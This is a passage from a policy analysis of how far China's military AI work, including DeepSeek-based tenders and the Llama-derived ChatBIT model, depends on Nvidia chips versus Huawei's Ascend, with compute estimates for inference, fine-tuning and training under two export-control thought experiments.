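Image and signal analysis is the easiest case for domestic chips. A large object-detection network needs roughly 250 billion operations to process a 640-by-640-pixel image. A satellite picture of 20,000 by 20,000 pixels divides into about a thousand images of that size, which a single 910C running at a fifth of its peak speed would process in less than two seconds. Networks for analyzing radar and sonar signals are often smaller. Bresnick says advanced chips aren't necessary for this kind of work, and a contractor's white paper already describes a Huawei-based system for it.

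Language models need more memory. The 140-gigabyte model in the PLA laboratory's tender fits on two 910Cs or two H100s. To produce each token, the chips must read the whole model from memory. At peak bandwidth, two 910Cs could give a single user about 46 tokens a second, two H100s about 48, and two 950PRs about 23, all faster than people read. Two 910Cs also have room for about fifty conversations of 4,000 tokens each, so 4,000 chips could serve 100,000 officers at once. The university's cluster has roughly that many chips under the generous assumption above.

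PLA authors agree that domestic chips can meet the military's demand. According to the Jamestown Foundation, they credit DeepSeek's efficient models with letting advanced reasoning run on Ascend chips and Huawei's Kirin phone processors. Some of their claims deserve suspicion because officials treat DeepSeek as a political achievement. Researchers at an Army academy reportedly called DeepSeek's V3 more compact than R1, though the full versions of both have 671 billion parameters. Other defence researchers complained of irregular response times and of tests too small to support firm conclusions.

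Commercial practice is better evidence. DeepSeek's service runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. Bloomberg found in September 2025 that Alibaba and Tencent used Huawei's best chips largely to run finished models (republished in Gulf News as *Huawei to double output of AI chip as Nvidia wavers in China*). Chinese officials also seem to distinguish between running models and advanced research. Bresnick cites reports that they told AI companies to run models on domestic chips while considering Nvidia's H200 for advanced research. USCC's *Two Loops* (2026), a paper on Chinese industry, adds that open models reduce the computing needed to put AI to use.

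Huawei's Ascend chips are poorly suited to physics simulation. Engineers who model airflow or nuclear explosions usually want 64-bit numbers, because rounding errors build up over millions of steps, and Huawei designed Ascend for the 8-bit and 16-bit arithmetic of neural networks. Research groups have also spent years building large simulation programs in CUDA. The PLA would need a different domestic processor for this work, and it has made one before. In 2015 the United States stopped Intel from supplying accelerators for Tianhe-2, a supercomputer built by the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. The university designed a replacement, the Matrix-2000, and by 2018 the upgraded machine was about 80 percent faster than the original. This is the closest thing to a real trial of thought experiment (A).

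Ascend's matrix arithmetic is little help in cracking passwords, and the standard release of hashcat, the program a Cyberspace Force unit wanted to run, doesn't support the chip. Hashcat does run on AMD's graphics cards, and it should run on Chinese ones that follow the common OpenCL standard. Each guess is independent, so a unit can make up for slow chips by using more of them, though no number of chips from any maker will guess a long random password.

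Drones carry small, low-power processors, and the data-centre chips in the tenders cannot replace them. The House Select Committee complains that US controls on AI chips do not cover the chips behind China's progress in robotics. If Nvidia's small chips became unavailable too, Chinese factories would be well placed to replace them. In an example from Epoch AI, 70 percent of phone-sized dies are usable, but at the same defect density only 12 percent of dies as large as those in leading AI chips would be. Small chips also ship in far greater numbers than large ones, with Huawei selling tens of millions of phones.

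### Priority and security

There is little evidence that the military gets chips first. In 2025 Huawei reserved about 100,000 910Cs for its own cloud business and possibly some state-linked projects, according to Bloomberg's sources. "State-linked" could mean a provincial data centre rather than a military project. The 2010 National Defense Mobilization Law lets the state requisition civilian goods, but only in an emergency, after it has declared a mobilization.

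Huawei admitted in September 2026 that supply cannot keep up with demand (Peddie, 2026, *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again*). Beijing has added to demand by instructing data centres to buy more than half their chips from Chinese producers, and the price of the 950PR has reportedly risen by about 20 percent. Nvidia's "millions" is therefore roughly the number of Ascend chips made since 2024, but few of them are "to spare".

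Still, the military hardly needs priority over other buyers when its total demand is a few percent of output. A laboratory that wants twenty chips can pay 20 percent more for them. The PLA would need priority if it wanted tens of thousands of chips at once.

In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over security concerns about alleged tracking and remote shutdown functions in the H20. Nvidia denied that its chips have back doors. The regulator has some grounds for worry, because the House Select Committee wants the US Congress to pass the Chip Security Act, which would require exported chips to have a way of verifying their location.

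This worry matters more for weapons than for experiments. A missile unit needs spare parts for decades and can't accept even a small chance of sabotage. A laboratory with an offline server can finish its project whatever Washington does next. Chinese companies also risk a cut-off, but they still bought $2.4 billion worth of Nvidia chips in a single quarter of 2026, so the risk isn't decisive. Domestic chips also don't remove the risk entirely. A teardown of the 910C found dies from TSMC and memory from South Korean companies, so a PLA buyer who fears foreign suppliers should prefer the 950PR.

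Habit and convenience could plausibly explain why PLA units keep asking for Nvidia chips, despite the trouble of resellers and failed tenders, even if domestic chips are sufficient. The July 2024 tender for supercomputer time, for instance, accepted either the A100 or the V100, a 2017 chip with about an eighth of the H100's speed on AI arithmetic. A buyer willing to accept a V100 probably cares more about running existing code than about performance.

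Prices make convenience a more plausible reason for requesting Nvidia chips. Epoch AI assumes a 950DT costs about $20,000, so the thirty-two needed to match sixteen H100s would cost about $640,000. At the price Shenzhen University paid, sixteen H100s cost about $570,000. For similar money, the Nvidia buyer also avoids rewriting software. But any request for Nvidia chips could be attributed to convenience, so it matters what units did after a tender for them failed.

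### If only the military lost its Nvidia chips

In thought experiment (A), replacing the hardware would be the smaller problem. The generous count of public requests comes to 12,400 H100s, and Huawei produces the equivalent in about five days, according to Epoch AI's main estimate. Delivery would take longer because other customers are already waiting.

Rewriting the software would take more time. If each of WireScreen's 540 records stood for a separate project, and each project took one engineer three months, the work would total 135 engineer-years. A military with its own technical university could supply that labor, but the people who know the old code best would have to set aside their current work. Image analysis and language models would probably be running again within weeks or a few months. Large simulation programs could take a year or more, and some projects would probably never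 restart.

Most of the PLA's known AI work therefore doesn't strictly depend on Nvidia chips, though some of the simulation work may for a time. Nvidia's statement that domestic chips cover "all" military applications is too strong, since it doesn't account for that simulation work or for whatever the PLA does in secret.

A year's delay in simulation could still matter to Washington, even if the PLA eventually gets the same result, because military superiority is relative. In *Why Nvidia's AI chips matter to China's military, according to an expert* (Martin and Al-Waheidi, 2026), Gregory Allen, who helped develop AI weapons at the Pentagon, warns that advanced American chips reaching China could threaten US military superiority. Losing access to new models from Chinese companies may hurt the PLA more than the delay, but in thought experiment (A) those companies keep their Nvidia chips and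 go on supplying the PLA with them.

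## Whether limits on training compute matter for military AI

In thought experiment (B), China's civilian companies lose their Nvidia chips too, and the PLA has to rely on whatever models they can train without them. There is a simple argument that limits on training compute would hurt companies like DeepSeek but barely affect the PLA. It depends on three claims: the PLA mostly adapts and runs models that others have trained, this takes little computing, and anyone can download good models whatever Washington does about chips.

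### ChatBIT

ChatBIT, the best-known Chinese military language model, fits this argument closely. *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use*, a November 2024 Reuters report by Pomfret and Pang, describes a paper on the model by six Chinese researchers. Some worked at two institutes of the Academy of Military Science, the PLA's leading research body, and others at the Beijing Institute of Technology and Minzu University. They fine-tuned a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama, Meta's open-weight model, on 100,000 military dialogue records. ChatBIT was meant to gather intelligence and answer questions for commanders.

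Reports are unclear about which version of Llama was fine-tuned. Reuters names Llama 2 but dates its release to February 2023, when Meta released the first Llama. Cheung (2024), in *PRC Adapts Meta’s Llama for Military and Security AI Applications*, also mentions Llama 2 but describes a model trained on one trillion tokens and cites the paper on the first Llama. Both versions came in the same size, so fine-tuning takes the same amount of compute either way.

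The researchers reported that ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another Llama derivative, which was supposedly about 90 percent as good as GPT-4. The result is less impressive than it sounds because the comparison, according to Cheung, used BLEU and ROUGE, which measure how closely an answer's wording matches a reference text. A model fine-tuned on military dialogues will pick up military phrasing whether or not its judgement improves. In one example, ChatBIT correctly described the US Army Research Laboratory and Vicuna did not, but this mostly tests recall.

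Meta told Reuters that any PLA use of its models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy", but it can do little to enforce that policy once people have downloaded a model. Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called 100,000 records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used in ordinary training. A dataset that small limits how much a model can learn, but fine-tuning on it takes little compute, which makes the method attractive to a laboratory with few chips.

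Nobody outside the project seems to know whether the PLA ever put ChatBIT into service. Reuters could not confirm its capabilities or computing power.

The training compute is easy to estimate, though. If a record averages 500 tokens (an assumption), the data come to 50 million tokens. Training takes about six operations per parameter per token, so one pass through the data takes 6 × 13 billion × 50 million, or about 4 × 10¹⁸ operations. The table compares this with training the two Llamas and LongCat-2.0, a model that the Chinese delivery company Meituan released in June 2026. LongCat has 1.6 trillion parameters but uses about 48 billion for each token, and its estimate counts only those.

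| Job | Tokens | Operations | Time on one A100 at 40% efficiency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fine-tuning ChatBIT, one pass | 50 million | 4 × 10¹⁸ | 9 hours |
| Training the first Llama 13B | 1 trillion | 8 × 10²² | 20 years |
| Training Llama 2 13B | 2 trillion | 1.6 × 10²³ | 40 years |
| Training LongCat-2.0 | 35 trillion | 1 × 10²⁵ | 2,600 years |

Training Llama 2 13B took about 40,000 times as much computing as the fine-tuning, or 20,000 times if the researchers started from the first Llama. Even if they made ten passes over the data and repeated the whole job ten times because of mistakes, they would have finished in under five days on a server with eight A100s. They would have had enough memory, too. Cheung reports that Chinese military researchers use low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original parameters unchanged and trains small extra matrices, so a 13-billion-parameter model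 fits on a single A100.

Limits on chip sales to China could not have prevented any of this, because Meta, an American company, gave the model away. They also could not have prevented two experiments with Llama 2 at state defence firms. Researchers at the aircraft maker AVIC used it in a simulation to choose settings for jamming enemy radar, which raised the system's score by 25 to 31 percent. Researchers at Norinco studied using it to control simulated troops.

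### Military demand for DeepSeek and Qwen

Since then military buyers have turned to Chinese models. The Jamestown Foundation found dozens of PLA procurement documents from about six months of 2025 that explicitly called for tools based on DeepSeek. McFaul and Bresnick describe several such tenders:

- In March 2025 a unit in Anhui wanted a cyber range (a practice network for hackers) that could connect to DeepSeek and other large models, with functions including "intelligent attack" and "intelligent penetration".
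- In August 2025 another unit wanted a DeepSeek system for translation, document drafting, flight-path analysis and comparing images.
- Other tenders sought a DeepSeek-based command system for groups of unmanned vehicles, and a DeepSeek model for "psychological attack" and propaganda.

Alibaba's Qwen turns up as well, for example in the May 2025 tender for sixteen H100s.

In each case the buyer wanted an existing model built into a system. That supports the claim that the PLA mostly adapts models that others have made, although it might be able to do more. If every server in the National University of Defense Technology's cluster held eight A800s, the cluster could do as much arithmetic in about eight months as training LongCat-2.0 required. There is no sign that the university has tried to train such a model, and it has little reason to, because DeepSeek's models are free to download.

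Some PLA authors doubt that the models are ready. Researchers at the Army Artillery and Air Defense Academy wrote that DeepSeek's V3 sometimes produces unstable or high-risk tactical outputs, such as assigning targets too aggressively. Other analysts worry that an enemy could study or manipulate a model whose files are public. The Jamestown Foundation called adoption "nascent" in late 2025.

American chip controls can affect DeepSeek, although they could not affect the supply of Llama. McFaul and Bresnick therefore reply that because many of the models the PLA adopts come from companies that trained them on American-designed chips, slowing those companies would eventually slow the PLA. They add that Chinese developers reportedly also trained some models on the outputs of American ones, which chip controls don't prevent. Their argument is sound, but it also requires that the companies be unable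 to do as well on Chinese chips and that the resulting delay be long enough to matter to a military.

### Which chips trained the models

For the models in the 2025 tenders, the evidence favours McFaul and Bresnick. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 Nvidia H800s, as Tom's Hardware notes. *Why China isn't about to leap ahead of the West on compute* (Blablová and Rahman, 2025) found that more than 90 percent of 130 Chinese language models released between 2017 and 2024 were trained on Western hardware. The first model reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, from iFlytek, appeared only in January 2024.

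Counts like this depend on what developers disclose. Hugging Face's *AI Hardware Choices are Highly Variable and Sparsely Disclosed* found no information about the hardware used for at least 40 percent of top models. A company with smuggled Nvidia chips has an obvious reason not to disclose them, but so does a company using Huawei chips, because American rules make that legally risky, so it is hard to tell which way the missing data would move the figure.

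The more serious problem is that the count ends in 2024. Training starts with pre-training, an expensive stage that uses trillions of tokens, followed by post-training, which covers fine-tuning and other refinement. In *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings* (24 June 2026), Wu, Denain and Ho's best guess was that Chinese companies often use domestic chips to run models but rarely to pre-train large ones. Meituan released LongCat-2.0 six days later.

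According to the documentation for Meituan's *LongCat-2.0* model, the company did the entire training run on "AI ASIC superpods", large groups of tightly linked AI chips. Meituan said it used more than 50,000 domestic chips but, as The Decoder points out, did not name the maker. In *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims*, Tech Buzz China and Cunningham (2026) infer the likely chip from Meituan's disclosure that each one had less memory than an H800. That rules out Huawei's 910C and 950 series and suggests the older Ascend 910B or something similar. They estimate that the final run would have taken about 33 days on 50,000 such chips.

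A Chinese company can now train a very large model without Nvidia, using chips that are no longer Huawei's best. Meituan, the model's developer, reports a score of 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a set of real software-engineering tasks, against 58.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8. Third-party benchmarks place the model lower, around the level of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, which is far from Google's best.

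Meituan released a successor, LongCat-2.5, in November. It beat Claude Opus 5 on several benchmarks whose results Meituan published, including one of Meituan's own, but trailed it on a test of command-line work, according to 智东西's *美团发1.6万亿参数新模型，通用Agent测试超Opus-5，国产芯特别优化* (2026). Its licence lets anyone use and retrain it (杨, *LongCat‑2.5 正式开源*, 2026), so the PLA could download it today.

Judging by the tenders, DeepSeek matters more to the PLA, but its reliance on Nvidia chips for training is less clear. Its earlier attempt to train on Huawei's Ascend chips failed. In an August 2025 press report on that failure, *Upcoming DeepSeek AI model failed to train using Huawei’s chips*, the Berkeley researcher Ritwik Gupta said that leading models trained on Huawei's chips were "a matter of time". When DeepSeek previewed V4 in April 2026, Huawei said its chips had done part of the training of V4-Flash,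 the smaller version, while DeepSeek did not say whether it had also used Nvidia's (The Daily Star's *DeepSeek previews new V4 model, runs on Huawei chips*). Tom's Hardware wrote that DeepSeek trained V4 on Ascend, which is more than Huawei claimed, but an unnamed American official told Reuters that DeepSeek had used Nvidia's most advanced chips.

DeepSeek most likely used Huawei chips for some of the post-training. According to a leaked transcript of an investor meeting, its founder said the company had been allocated about 16,000 of them. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham calculate that this is enough to run DeepSeek's service and do much of its post-training, but they found no evidence that DeepSeek used Huawei hardware for pre-training.

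DeepSeek now reportedly plans to train its next model, V5, on Huawei's Ascend 950 chips, probably in 2027 (TechNode, *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips*, 2026; Li, *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027*, 2026). If that works, it will largely remove the direct link between Nvidia's chips and the PLA's favourite models. If DeepSeek goes back to Nvidia, as it did in 2025, McFaul and Bresnick's case will look stronger.

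Developers can adapt a finished model on Huawei's chips. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes how a team at the Shenzhen Loop Area Institute used Ascend 910Cs to specialize DeepSeek's V4 models in operations research, the mathematics of scheduling, transport and supply. The team used continued pre-training and about 10,000 curated examples. V4-Flash's average score rose from about 61 to 72 percent, slightly above that of OpenAI's GPT-5.4-Mini. The work was civilian, but a military logistics department has the same kinds of problem. The team applied ChatBIT's method to a model more than a hundred times larger and used no Nvidia chips in the adaptation.

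The engineering was harder than for ChatBIT. With the standard open-source settings, the larger V4-Pro reached less than 12 percent of the chips' theoretical speed. The team raised that to 34 percent, partly by rewriting low-level code. A PLA laboratory without engineers who could do this would have to accept the lower speed or, more sensibly, choose a smaller model.

### When running models stops being cheap

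ChatBIT answered questions one at a time. Newer systems work as agents, which plan, use tools and check their own results over many steps. Such tasks need substantially more computing than chat, according to Quartz (2026). A military that wanted large teams of agents would therefore need many more chips than one that wanted a chatbot.

Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that 16,000 Ascend chips running V4-Pro could realistically process 3.1 to 4.8 trillion tokens a day, counting both text read and text written. If an agent working around the clock processes 50 million tokens a day, most of them from rereading its own files and history, 10,000 agents would need roughly 1,700 to 2,600 chips, which the PLA could obtain. A million agents would need 170,000 to 260,000 chips, or 11 to 17 percent of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026. At that scale, the military would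 be competing seriously with civilian users for chips.

Adaptation is also taking more computation. In reinforcement learning, a model makes many attempts at a task and learns from the ones that succeed. The sixteen H200s that Northwestern Polytechnical's cybersecurity school apparently rented for seven months could do up to 30,000 times the arithmetic of one training pass over ChatBIT's fine-tuning data. That upper limit is about three-quarters of the arithmetic originally used to train Llama 2 13B.

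ChatBIT took little computing, but using large numbers of AI agents in the future would take much more. Even so, sixteen chips is a small order, and most of the work in reinforcement learning consists of running the model, which Huawei's chips do comparatively well. Heavy use of agents would give Washington a reason to restrict the total number of chips in China, but it wouldn't make the PLA's own work depend on Nvidia's chips in particular.

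### How long the delay would be

In thought experiment (B) the PLA keeps V4, Qwen and LongCat, so what it loses is time in getting their successors.

Moonshot AI's Kimi K3, which some Western commentators regard as close to the best American models, illustrates how much longer training takes on Huawei's chips. Tech Buzz China and Cunningham estimate that its pre-training took about 2.4 × 10²⁵ operations. A cluster of 50,000 Ascend 950DTs would need about 49 days to do that, and the same number of Nvidia's GB300s about five. The final run may be a fifth or less of all the computing that goes into a model, because developers try many designs first. If it is a fifth, and computing is the only constraint, the whole project would take about eight months on the Huawei cluster and less than one on the Nvidia cluster. No Chinese company is known to have 50,000 GB300s, so giving up Nvidia would probably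 delay a company with priority access to Huawei's output by less than those seven months.

Most companies would not get priority access to chips. If a project on the scale of K3 uses 50,000 to 100,000 chips for much of a year, China could run between two and five such projects at once by using all of the roughly 240,000 Ascend chips from 2026 that have Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory. China would have fewer leading developers, and the PLA would have fewer models to choose from.

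The delay would probably grow. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* estimates that Huawei will produce less than 4 percent as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 if it cannot get foreign memory. It seems reasonable to guess that the first generation of models after the cut-off would be delayed by six months to a year, and later ones by more, though the evidence is thin.

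### What a delay is worth to the PLA

A delay of a few months in releasing a model can matter even to an armed force that adopts technology slowly. China's military does seem to adopt models slowly, since the ChatBIT paper appeared more than a year after the first Llama. But if every model takes two years to get from release to service, a model released six months late also enters service six months late. The delay disappears only when something else is holding the project up, such as missing data, unfinished testing or a network that isn't secure enough.

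The PLA also starts AI projects quickly. The Anhui unit asked for its DeepSeek cyber range about two months after DeepSeek released its R1 model. PLA tenders also set short deadlines, though most are for experiments and prototypes. Once a system works with one language model, replacing that model with a newer one is fairly easy. Gupta called models "commodities that can be easily swapped out". A six-month delay at DeepSeek would therefore delay a unit that already runs such a system by close to six months.

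How much those months of delay matter depends on the task. Last year's model does nearly as well at translating documents or answering questions about foreign laboratories. The delay matters more for cyber attacks, because defenders use new models to find and repair the same weaknesses that attackers are looking for, and an attacker six months behind may find few left. The effect on tactical advice is harder to judge. If better models will fix over-aggressive targeting, a delay keeps the PLA waiting for a system it can trust. But newer chips would make little difference if commanders would distrust any model until they had tested it for years.

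American open-weight models also limit how far behind the PLA could fall. The third-party benchmarks that place LongCat-2.0 near Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite also place it near Nemotron 3 Ultra, an open-weight model from Nvidia. The PLA researchers behind ChatBIT built it on an American model, though others might hesitate to do the same. However far Chinese developers fell behind in thought experiment (B), the PLA could still download the best open-weight model released by an American company.
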